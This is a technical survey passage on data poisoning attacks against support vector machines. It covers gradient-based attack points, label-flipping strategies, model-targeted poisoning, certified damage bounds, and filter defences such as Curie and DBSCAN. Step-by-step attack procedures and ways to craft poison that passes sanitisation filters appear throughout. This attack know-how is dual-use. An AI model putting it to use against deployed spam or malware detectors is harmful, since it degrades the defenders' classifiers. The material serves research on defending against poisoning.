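The change in L is the sum of −yₖ·Δg(xₖ) over the validation points with positive hinge loss, and computing it for each feature gives the gradient. The final formula in the 2012 paper lacks the minus sign, so an attack that followed it as written would lower the loss. It also omits some terms that matter if the attack point lies exactly on the edge of the margin.

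The whole gradient is proportional to α_c, so a point with α_c = 0 has no influence, whichever way the attacker nudges it. Demontis and colleagues point out that α_c is larger when regularisation is weak, which helps explain why SVMs with a large C are easier to poison.

The attack point enters these equations only through the kernel, whose derivatives evasion attacks also use. The attacker can therefore design an actual input even when the SVM uses a Gaussian kernel. Earlier poisoning attacks on kernel methods could produce points only in the kernel's feature space.

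### A worked gradient

The four training points now have a second feature that is always 0, and C = 1. The attacker adds the point (5, 0) with a negative label. Retraining gives w = (0.29, 0) and b = −0.14. The points at 4 and −3 are on the edge of the margin, while the point at 3 and the attack point violate it. The attacker's validation set contains one malicious input, (3, 1), with a score of 0.71 and a loss of 0.29.

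If the attacker moves the point right by a small distance δ, the equations for the edge points at 4 and −3 are

28Δα + Δb − 4δ = 0 and −21Δα + Δb + 3δ = 0

where Δα is the change in each of their multipliers. (The condition on the multipliers forces the two changes to be equal.) The solution is Δα = δ/7 and Δb = 0. Substituting these values shows that the SVM's response cancels the disturbance exactly, so no score changes anywhere.

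Moving the point up, along the second feature, doesn't change the multipliers of the two edge points, because both have the value 0 on that feature. The score of (3, 1) falls by δ and its loss rises by δ, so the gradient points straight up. When the attack point reaches (5, 1), the weights are (0.29, −1), and the malicious input now scores −0.29 and gets through.

The second feature never varied in the clean data, so no clean point counteracted this change. A hundred training images with 784 pixels each must also have many directions in which they don't vary, which may be one reason small training sets are so easy to poison.

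### The attack, step by step

The full attack repeats this calculation many times:

1. Copy a training example from the class under attack and flip its label. This is the first version of the attack point.
2. Retrain the SVM with the attack point included.
3. Find the validation points with a positive hinge loss and compute the gradient of L.
4. Move the attack point a fixed short distance t in the direction of the gradient.
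5. If the point has left the permitted region, project it back onto the edge.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss rises by less than a small tolerance ε.

The steps have to be short because the equations hold only while every training point stays in its group. Biggio and colleagues chose not to test several step lengths at each move, since each test would require retraining. They reduced the computation in step 2 with incremental training, which updates the existing solution instead of starting again. Demontis and colleagues later searched for the best step length, testing up to 20 at each move, and their attacks usually finished after about a hundred moves.

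The attack can also stall if the starting point is already close to the region where its false label would be correct. The point may then end up beyond the margin with α_c = 0, where the gradient is zero and the attack stops. To add several points, the attacker crafts them one at a time, which is simpler than optimising them together but may miss combinations that would do more damage.

### How far one point can reach

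Capping the multipliers at C limits the influence of a single point less than one might expect. These are the results for the original one-feature example with C = 1 and the attack point in different places:

| Attack point (labelled negative) | α_c | w | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.5 |
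| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 | None: everything is negative |

From 5 onwards, the attack point's multiplier is at its cap, but its contribution to the weight still grows in size with distance. The clean points' multipliers rise to offset it, but they have the same cap. When the attack point reaches 10, the clean points at 3, 4 and −3 all have α = 1. Together they contribute 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 to the weight, which the attack point's −10 cancels. With a weight of zero, the SVM gives every input a score of −1 and accepts all malware.

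With a linear kernel, the loss can keep rising as the attack point moves outwards, so the search needs a limit on the size of the point. The defender's features often have such a limit already, because pixel values and capped word counts are bounded.

With a Gaussian kernel, however, the attack point directly changes the score by at most C, and this effect fades with distance. A Gaussian SVM with γ = 0.5, trained on the same five points with the attack point at 10, gives all four clean points their correct scores of 1 or −1. The attack still does some harm, because b falls from 0 to −0.29 and the SVM now flags only inputs between about 1.5 and 5.5. But moving the attack point from 10 to 1,000 would do no further harm. To make the SVM accept malicious inputs near 3 and 4, the attacker would have to put points close to them.

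The table also shows how a gradient search can miss the best attack. Moving the point between about 2.7 and 9.7 changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero. An attacker who starts at 5 therefore stops there and never tries 10.

Finding the best attack is difficult even for simpler training problems. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression, whose training problem is smooth and has exactly one solution. This let them replace the inner level with an equation, which turned the two levels into one exact problem. On eight datasets, their version gave much tighter limits on the damage any attack could do, but proving that a particular attack was the best remained hard.

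### Poisoned digits

Biggio and colleagues first tested their attack on artificial data with two features and 25 training points per class. They also computed the loss for attack points across the surrounding area to check whether the search had found a good position. Against a linear SVM, the attack point moved to a corner of the permitted square. With a Gaussian kernel, it stopped at a peak in the loss inside the area, where an attack point also caused the SVM to make the most errors.

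They then attacked linear SVMs with C = 1 that separated pairs of handwritten digits: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM learned from 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. One attack point raised the error rate on the test images from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack point started as an image with a flipped label, and the error rose well above what the flip alone had caused.

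The altered images look like a blend of the two digits. The lower part of the 7 became straighter, like a 1, while the bottom of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8. The 4 gained a faint ring that made it resemble a 0.

The single-point result overstates the damage one point usually does. Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 chapter that they ran each attack from five starting points and kept the best result. When they averaged over many runs without restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4 to 6 per cent of the training data to reach the same error rate. Results also varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small samples.

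Later tests suggest that digit classifiers are harder to poison than early experiments indicated. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise the early experiments for using very small datasets. They ran four newer attacks on linear SVMs, adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean training data, and kept the most damaging result for each task. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, by about 9 points for photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points for the Enron emails. They link the difference partly to the data, because compact classes that are far apart are harder to poison. The size of the region where the attacker may place points also matters.

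### What the attacker has to know and control

In their 2012 attack, Biggio and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the attacker has the defender's training data. They suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning points crafted on a surrogate against other classifiers, using 500 training images of 8s and 9s, with poison making up as much as 20 per cent of the training set. The points damaged these classifiers too. They sometimes did more damage than points crafted on the target, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the search find a better position. Nonlinear classifiers were generally harder to poison than linear ones. Random forests resisted poisoning well, perhaps because they can fit a strange training point without changing their decisions elsewhere.

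Getting poisoned points into the training set can be easy. Public malware repositories accept outside samples, and honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) collect whatever attackers send them. Controlling the labels is harder. If a spam filter learns from its users' judgements, for example, a spammer can't force them to mark a message as legitimate. The message must both damage the filter and lead users to mislabel it, and the 2012 method doesn't account for this second requirement.

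As with evasion, the attacker must also turn the computed features into a real email or program.

### Steering the SVM towards a chosen model

Some attackers want something more specific than a high error rate, such as getting one group of inputs misclassified. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, divide the task in two. The attacker first picks a target model that makes the desired mistakes, then adds points until training produces something close to it. The second part works as follows:

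1. Train a model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
2. Find the input and label for which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set, and repeat until the largest gap is small enough.

For example, suppose the attacker wants to turn the original one-feature SVM (w = 0.33, b = 0) into a target SVM with w = 1 and b = −2, which puts the boundary at 2. For a point at 1 with a negative label, the original SVM has a loss of 1.33 and the target has a loss of 0. No other point has a larger gap, so the attack adds this one to the training data. With C = 1, retraining then gives exactly the target SVM.

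In general the attack needs many points. Suya and colleagues prove that, for suitably regularised convex models, the largest remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T after T points. Targets that fit the clean data well are easier to reach. The attacker doesn't need to fix the number of points beforehand.

They also derive a minimum number of points the attacker must add. With too few, another model has a lower total loss than the target, and training will produce that model instead. In the example, the target's training objective on the clean data is 0.44 higher than the original SVM's. Each added point can close this gap by at most 1.33, so the attacker needs at least 0.44/1.33 = 0.33 points, which rounds up to one.

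The main comparison was with the KKT attack, an earlier method by Koh and others that tries to reach the target with many copies of just two distinct points. These are some of the results for linear SVMs:

| Task and attacker's aim | Clean training points | Poison points | Computed minimum | Accuracy before | After this attack | After KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records: misclassify one group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 100% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
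| Digits 1 and 7: 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Digits 1 and 7: 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Dogs and fish: 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 98.5% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

The first row gives accuracy within the group under attack, low-income people whom the attacker wanted the SVM to classify as high-income. On this group, the new attack did much better than the KKT attack and used only about 12 per cent more points than the computed minimum. When the goal was to raise the overall error rate, the KKT attack was about as good or slightly better. The gap between the points used and the minimum was also larger for this goal, so more efficient attacks may exist.

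The digit results are very different from those of 2012. To raise the error rate to about 5 per cent, this attacker had to add poisoning points equal to 13 per cent of the clean training set, despite knowing all the training data and being able to choose any features and labels for the points.

### Poisoning without retraining

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether attacks on linear classifiers need to solve the two-level problem. Their method, BetaPoisoning, puts the attack points where one class is most crowded and gives them the other class's label. The attacker needs some examples from the crowded class, but not the defender's training set or the trained model.

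The attacker could search for the most crowded place by adjusting every pixel, but BetaPoisoning simplifies the task. It builds each attack point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples,

x_c = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ

and adjusts only the weights βᵢ to maximise an estimate of how densely the class fills the space around x_c. About 15 examples were enough for handwritten digits, so the search had 15 unknowns instead of 784. For colour photographs it had 30 instead of 3,072.

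The crowded region is often far from where a single point would do the most damage, but several ordinary-looking points can have the same effect as one extreme point. In the one-feature example, the middle of the malicious class is 3.5, and one negative point there moves the boundary only to 0.5. Two such points reduce the weight to zero and make the SVM accept everything, as a single point at 10 does.

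Cinà and colleagues compared their method with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs, with poison making up as much as 20 per cent of the training set. These are the times needed to craft all the points at the highest level:

| Images | Poison points | 2012 attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 123–168 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Colour photographs | 75 | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |

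BetaPoisoning did about as much damage to the digit classifiers as the slower attack, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. The training sets contained only 300 or 400 clean images, so the comparison is weak evidence about damage to larger ones. Its poisoning points are also easy to spot, because they cluster near the centre of one class but carry another class's label. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) found that simple distance checks designed for this attack could detect them.

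## How much training data must an attacker control?

An attacker must control from about 1 per cent to well over half of the training data, depending on the attacker's aim, the choice of points and the layout of the classes. An attacker who poisons 3 per cent of the data can cripple a spam filter trained on the Enron emails but barely affects a digit classifier. Flipping a well-chosen 20 per cent of the labels has reduced two-class SVMs almost to guessing. Random flips do much less harm, especially when there are many classes.

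### Choosing which labels to flip

Unlike the gradient attacks, an attack that changes only labels can't move a training point to where it would do the most damage. Its effect depends on which existing points the attacker mislabels. The earlier one-feature SVM learned from legitimate points at −4 and −3 and malicious ones at 3 and 4, with C = 1. If the attacker flips the label at 3, the boundary moves to somewhere between 3 and 4. Flipping the label at 4 instead reduces the weight to zero, and the SVM classifies every input as legitimate.

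An attacker can't try every combination of labels to flip, even on a small dataset, because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give four shortcuts in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. In each, the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and wants the retrained SVM to predict the original labels poorly.

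The first shortcut, alfa, revises an attack from 2012. It looks for false labels that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained one would fit well:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. For each point, work out how much flipping the label would raise the hinge loss.
2. Do the same for the new SVM, whose losses all start at zero.
3. Flip the labels for which the first increase exceeds the second by the most.
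4. Retrain the new SVM on the flipped labels, and repeat from step 2 until the choice settles.

In the one-feature example, flipping the label at 3 raises the original SVM's loss by 2, and flipping the one at 4 raises it by 2.33. The attack therefore starts by flipping the label at 4 or at its mirror image, −4.

The second method, alfa-cr, temporarily treats labels as numbers that can take any value within a range. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss, as in gradient poisoning, and at regular intervals flips the labels whose values have changed most.

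With alfa-tilt, the attacker tries many sets of flips and keeps the one that turns the weight vector through the largest angle. It favours points that lie well on their correct side, and uses a random hyperplane to find flips that push the boundary the same way. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would make the angle as small as possible.)

The last method, correlated clusters, builds sets of label flips by trial and error. The attacker retrains the SVM for each candidate set and keeps the sets that cause the most errors, which takes far more computing time.

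### Chosen flips against random ones

Xiao and colleagues first tested the attacks on two artificial datasets, one that a straight line can divide and one that needs a curve. Each SVM learned from 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled. These are the error rates on 800 other points:

| Labels flipped | Linear SVM, straight data | Gaussian SVM, straight data | Gaussian SVM, curved data |
|---|---|---|---|
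| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Random (best of ten draws) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Nearest to the boundary | 4.1% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| alfa | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| alfa-cr | 8.0% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| alfa-tilt | 5.1% | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0% | 11.9% | 21.8% |

Against the linear SVM, alfa and alfa-tilt did no more damage than random flips. But the random row shows the most damaging of ten draws, so accidental labelling errors would usually do less harm than that. The Gaussian SVMs suffered most from the four planned attacks.

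In the previous section, a Gaussian kernel limited the damage from a poisoned point far from the other data. It doesn't protect the SVM here, because every mislabelled point sits among genuine ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary may also be easier to distort than a straight one. Flipping the labels of the farthest points barely affected the Gaussian SVMs, probably because they can treat each of those points as a small local exception.

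The gap was wider on five real datasets, with 500 training samples from each. When the attacker flipped 20 per cent of the labels, the four planned attacks raised the error rate to almost 50 per cent, about the same as guessing between two equally common classes. The three simple strategies barely raised it to 30 per cent. The pattern was similar for linear and Gaussian SVMs, except that flipping the farthest labels worked fairly well against linear ones. All these results show the worst case, because they assume an attacker who has full knowledge and can change any label as easily as any other.

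### Random flips and the number of classes

Bhargava and Stamp (2025) call the SVM "remarkably robust" in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*. Their SVM was about 96 per cent accurate on clean data, and its accuracy hardly changed until more than 60 per cent of the training labels were wrong. It dropped slightly at 70 per cent and steeply after that.

This doesn't contradict the results of Xiao and colleagues, because both the attack and the task were different. Bhargava and Stamp chose the labels at random, at the same rate in every class. Their SVM sorted 8,054 samples of Windows malware into seven families and did not have to recognise legitimate software.

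With seven classes, the wrong labels can spread out. Suppose each flipped label is equally likely to become any of the other six. At a flip rate of 60 per cent, 40 per cent of a family's samples still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only 10 per cent. The true label therefore remains the commonest. In general, with k classes, this lasts until the flip rate reaches

(k − 1)/k

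which is 86 per cent for seven classes but only 50 per cent for two. The SVM began to fail somewhat earlier than 86 per cent. The limit would be lower if the replacement labels favoured the larger families, and one family made up 54 per cent of the samples. A designer can't apply the 60 per cent figure to an ordinary detector, which has two classes.

A model's resistance to one kind of poisoning also does not reliably predict its resistance to another. In the same tests, a random forest lost accuracy almost steadily as the flip rate rose to 60 per cent, although random forests had withstood the crafted poisoning points of Demontis and colleagues well.

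Paracha's doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (2025), tested two-class SVMs by flipping between 5 and 25 per cent of the labels at random in four datasets of network traffic and botnet activity. On two of the datasets, the SVM's performance levelled off once 15 per cent of the labels were wrong. On another, accuracy fell by about 35 per cent as the flip rate rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The thesis also lists attack success rates, but those for the SVM and for naive Bayes are identical in all 20 settings. This looks like a copying error, so the rates are best ignored.

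Paracha also designed an attack on models with more than two classes. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds the points farthest from its boundaries and changes their labels. SVMs with a polynomial kernel were not very sensitive to this attack on datasets of flowers (three classes), skin lesions (four) and handwritten digits (ten). This fits the table above, where flipping the labels of the farthest points had little effect on SVMs with curved boundaries. Across the six types of model tested, accuracy fell more steadily on the ten digits than on the three flower species.

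An SVM did worse in a test on a private 5G network at a recycling plant, where the classifier helped share radio spectrum between 5G and Wi-Fi. With 20 per cent of the training data poisoned, its accuracy fell by 6.6 per cent, the largest loss among the four types of model tested.

The thesis's most alarming figure is doubtful. Paracha reports that poisoning 10 per cent of the training data cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained SVM for diagnosing skin lesions from 74.5 to 36 per cent. But a separate count gives 55 mistakes on 151 test images, which is an error rate of 36 per cent and an accuracy of 64 per cent. Even before the attack, the SVM misclassified all 24 malignant lesions and was less accurate than labelling every image benign, which would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

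### An upper limit on the damage

Experiments can't rule out a better attack than the ones tested. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to bound the damage that any attack could do if the defender filters the training data, which limits the attacker to points in a permitted region. Suya and colleagues prove a simpler bound of the same kind for linear classifiers.

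Let ε be the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. The argument has three steps:

1. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average hinge loss.
2. The loss on the poison is never negative. The poisoned SVM's loss on the clean data is therefore no larger than its loss on the clean data plus ε times its loss on the poison.
3. Training makes this combined loss as small as possible, so it can't be larger than the combined loss of the original SVM.

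It follows that

error after poisoning ≤ (original SVM's average loss on clean data) + ε · (its largest loss on any permitted point)

This version ignores the penalty on the weights, which matters little in a large dataset, and assumes that the clean training data represent future inputs well.

Suppose the one-feature SVM, with w = 0.33 and b = 0, had been trained on thousands of points like its original four. Its loss on the clean data is zero. If the filter admits values from −4 to 4, the worst permitted point has a negative label at 4 and a loss of 2.33. With 3 per cent poison, the error rate can't exceed 0.03 × 2.33 = 7 per cent. If the filter admits values from −40 to 40, the largest loss is 14.3 and the limit rises to 43 per cent.

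Steinhardt and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by searching for the model that performs best under the worst permitted poison, instead of using the original SVM. The same search produces poisoning points that make a strong attack. Even with a simple filter in place, 3 per cent poison could raise the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 12 to 23 per cent, whereas a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s was resilient.

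### What makes a dataset vulnerable

Suya and colleagues explain such differences with three quantities measured along the direction of the original SVM's weights. These are the distance between the average scores of the two classes, the standard deviation of scores within each class, and the size of the permitted region, meaning the range of scores that poisoned points could have.

They work out the best possible attack exactly for a simple case with one feature, two bell-shaped classes of equal spread σ, and a weight that can only be 1 or −1. The attacker needs only two kinds of point, mislabelled and placed at opposite ends of the permitted range. The poison then has one of two effects.

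If the permitted range is wide enough, poisoning reverses the sign of the weight and the SVM misclassifies most inputs. Otherwise, poisoning only shifts the boundary. When the class averages are 4σ apart, a shift of σ raises the error rate from 2.3 to 8.0 per cent. When they are 8σ apart, the same shift leaves it below 0.1 per cent. Greater separation also makes the weight harder to reverse, although a reversal then causes more errors.

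For real data, Suya and colleagues divide the separation by the spread and by the size of the region. Higher values of both ratios should mean a safer dataset. The table adds these ratios to the results from the previous section, where linear SVMs faced 3 per cent poison. (For dogs and fish, the paper's text gives a rise of about 9 points and its table gives 7.9.)

| Data | Error before | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
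|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Income records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Poisoned emails in the Enron dataset can take a range of scores about 100 times as wide as the distance between the class averages. The film reviews are probably vulnerable for the same reason, since text classifiers typically count thousands of words, which gives poisoned examples a wide range of possible scores.

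A low error rate on clean data is no sign of safety. Removing the 3 per cent of Enron emails nearest the boundary cut the initial error to 0.2 per cent but left the dataset just as easy to poison. The income records were hard to poison even though the SVM started with an error rate of 21.5 per cent. (For all the datasets, Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios only from test points that the original SVM classified correctly, which matters most for the income records.)

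The ratios show a correlation in seven datasets, two of which are nearly the same. Some more direct evidence suggests that the size of the region matters. When Suya and colleagues filtered the Enron training data, separation divided by size rose from 0.01 to 0.11 while the other ratio stayed almost the same. The error rate under attack fell from 34.8 to 28.8 per cent, a modest drop for such a large change in the ratio.

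### Changing a single decision

Some attackers care about only one input. A loan applicant, for example, may want a bank's classifier to approve their application. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how few training labels such an attacker must change. The attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not which one or how the victim trains it.

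One measure of a dataset's robustness for a given input is the smallest number of training labels that must be changed so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also gives the input the attacker's chosen label. Computing it requires finding a linear classifier that gives the input that label and disagrees with as few of the original labels as possible.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds the best answer in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They prove this by translating a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

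The translation gives each network point its own feature and adds one extra feature. Each point becomes a negative training example with a 1 for its own feature. Each link becomes a positive example with a 1 for each of its two endpoints and for the extra feature. The target input has a 1 only for the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

Suppose first that b = 0. The extra feature then needs a negative weight. A link can stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which requires flipping that endpoint's label. The flipped points must therefore touch every link. Touching all three links in a triangle takes two points, so the attacker needs two flips.

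The published proof does not account for a bias b that can vary. With every weight at 2/3 and b = −1, a classifier fits all the original labels and the attacker's chosen label, so the attacker doesn't need to flip any labels. An easy repair is to add enough positive training examples whose features are all zero. This rules out a negative b, and the argument then works as before.

The exact number is too hard to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small groups, solve the problem exactly for each group and add up the answers. This can't overestimate the true number, because any solution for the whole dataset also solves every group. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target input with the desired label, train a linear classifier and count the original training points it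 misclassifies.

These are the averages for five of their 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the changed labels gave the target input the desired label:

| Data | Training points | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit as a share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
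| Income records | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The two limits are usually far apart, so the true number is very uncertain. An attack can also be difficult even when the upper limit is small. Changing about 11 labels in the digit data makes the desired result possible for some linear classifier, but training often produces a different one, and the attack succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. On the income records, flipping additional random labels sharply reduced overall accuracy without making success more likely.

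A large upper limit can overstate how many labels an attacker must change. The definition requires a classifier that fits every changed label, so it also counts labels that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack, which the attacker doesn't have to change. On 6,920 sentences from film reviews, Gupta and colleagues found an average upper limit of 1,758 labels. IP-Relabel, an earlier method for an attacker who knows the victim's model and loss function, changed an average of 67 labels, about 1 per cent of the training set, and succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

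## Which defences against poisoning work, and what do they cost?

Simple filters remove crude poison with little computation, but attackers have built poison that passes most of them. In a comparison on a spam filter, the best defence was Sever, which removes training points that together pull the SVM in one direction. With 1 per cent poison, the spam filter's error rate never exceeded 7.3 per cent under Sever, but at worst reached 13 to 20 per cent under the other defences. Exact proofs that no attack can succeed exist only for training sets of at most a few hundred points.

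### Distance filters

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious points before training. Common filters include these:

- A sphere filter removes points far from the average of their class.
- A slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages.
- A nearest-neighbour filter removes points far from their closest neighbours.
- A loss filter trains an SVM first and removes the points with the largest hinge loss.

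In the earlier one-feature example, the legitimate points at −4 and −3 average −3.5. An attack point at 10 labelled legitimate is 13.5 away from that average, so a sphere filter easily removes it. But the defender usually has to compute the average from data that already contain the poison. Three attack points at 10 move the average to 4.6, which is closer to the poison than to the genuine points. The attack points outnumber the genuine ones here, but a smaller share of poison also shifts the average.

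A sphere filter is weaker when the data has many features. Suppose each of an email's 5,116 features typically varies by about 1. A typical email then lies about 72, the square root of 5,116, from the average. An attacker can place a poisoned email that far away in a single harmful direction, where genuine emails vary by only about 1, and the filter accepts it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, estimate that naive outlier removal tolerates a poisoned share of roughly 1/√d for d features. For these emails that is 1.4 per cent, ignoring constants.

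### Curie

A mislabelled point often looks ordinary until one compares its label with those of its neighbours. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, built a filter on this idea:

1. Reduce the number of features and group the training points into clusters, ignoring their labels.
2. Add the label to each point as an extra feature, multiplied by a weight ω.
3. Compute each point's average squared distance from others in its cluster.
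4. Remove points whose average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

In a cluster of nine genuine malicious points and one mislabelled copy, the copy's label differs from those of all nine neighbours, which adds ω² to its average. Each genuine point's label differs from that of only one of its nine neighbours, which adds ω²/9. This difference disappears if half the cluster is poison.

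Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, with a linear SVM and poison from Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack:

| Poison added | Accuracy without Curie | Accuracy with Curie | False alarms without Curie | False alarms with Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 93.4% | 99.1% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
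| 5% | 85.1% | 99.0% | 22.1% | 1.9% |

They conclude that the choice of ω matters little, but with 2 per cent poison, accuracy fell from 99.2 per cent for values between 1,000 and 5,000 to 91.7 per cent at ω = 10,000, which is worse than the 95.7 per cent of an SVM with no filter. If the distances followed a bell curve, the threshold would also discard about 5 per cent of the data even when there was no poison.

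Curie performed much less well in later tests. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) tested it against the same gradient attack on six datasets. Compared with an undefended SVM, the change in average error ranged from a 1.4 percentage point decrease to a 0.6 point increase. Against two other attacks, the largest decrease was 4.6 points. Curie may have done so well on images of 0s and 1s because they form compact, well-separated clusters.

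### DBSCAN and the search for the best subset

Curie finds its clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, use DBSCAN on its own as a filter, applying it to each class separately. A "core" point has more than a set number of training points within a distance r, and core points within r of each other join the same cluster. Any other point within r of a core point joins that core point's cluster. The defender keeps only the largest cluster in each class and trains the SVM on the points that remain.

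Ding and colleagues prove that this removes all the poison if every poisoned point lies at least δ outside the region its class occupies and the training set is large enough. The required size grows at least as fast as

(Δ/δ)^ρ

where Δ is the width of the region and ρ is its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. If the region is ten times as wide as δ, this factor is 100 for ρ = 2 and 10 billion for ρ = 10. The number of raw features doesn't enter the formula. Ding and colleagues consider the bound too cautious, because a filter can be useful without removing every poisoned point.

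In tests on artificial data and three real datasets, with up to 10 per cent poison in the real ones, DBSCAN's accuracy was more stable than that of the four distance filters as the share of poison grew. The loss and nearest-neighbour filters barely found the poison, with F1 scores below 0.1 on the artificial data. Most methods became much less accurate as the intrinsic dimension rose, which fits the theory.

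These tests favoured DBSCAN in two ways. Ding and colleagues adjusted r until the filter removed as many points as the attacker had added, a number a real defender would have to guess. They also used existing attacks that were not designed to evade DBSCAN. For a fixed r, an attacker could place a chain of points from the genuine cluster to the poison. With the five-neighbour setting used in the tests, two points at every step of length r would be enough, so a gap of 10r would take about 20 points.

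Instead of relying on these rules of thumb, an ideal defender would try every way of removing z points and keep the subset that gives the widest margin. Ding and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even for a one-class SVM, which only has to separate the data from the origin. They translate a standard logic puzzle into it. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. No boundary can separate both points from the origin, so the defender must remove one of them, which sets the variable to true or false. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another point, and the margin reaches a given width only if the choices satisfy every condition.

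Unless P = NP, the proof also rules out an approximation method whose running time grows only polynomially with both the data and the precision demanded. An efficient method that gets within, say, 10 per cent of the widest margin could still exist, because the gap the proof relies on shrinks as the puzzle grows. Ding and colleagues write that no efficient method can come within any given percentage of the widest margin, but their proof doesn't show that.

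### Poison that passes the filters

A year after Steinhardt and colleagues published their bound on poisoning damage, the same researchers designed attacks to get past a broad range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and training loss. With 3 per cent poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews.

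In these attacks, the attacker looks for the most damaging points that the filter would accept. The attacker also places the poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours with the same label and a nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them.

Coordination also defeats a loss filter, because the filter measures losses on an SVM that the poison has already changed. In the one-feature example with C = 1, a single attack point at 10 reduces the weight to zero and gives every input a score of −1. The attack point then has a loss of zero, while the genuine malicious points at 3 and 4 each have a loss of 2, so a loss filter would remove those two and keep the attack point.

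### Lowering C

A defender can also keep every training point and limit each one's influence. The simplest way is to strengthen regularisation by reducing C, which lowers the cap on the attack point's multiplier.

In the earlier two-feature example, the clean data never vary along the second feature. With C = 1, an attack point at (5, 1) gives that feature a weight of −1, and the malicious input (3, 1) evades detection with a score of −0.29. With C = 0.1, the weight is only −0.1, so the input scores 0.61 and the SVM detects it. Lowering C has no downside here, because the SVM trained on clean data is the same for both values.

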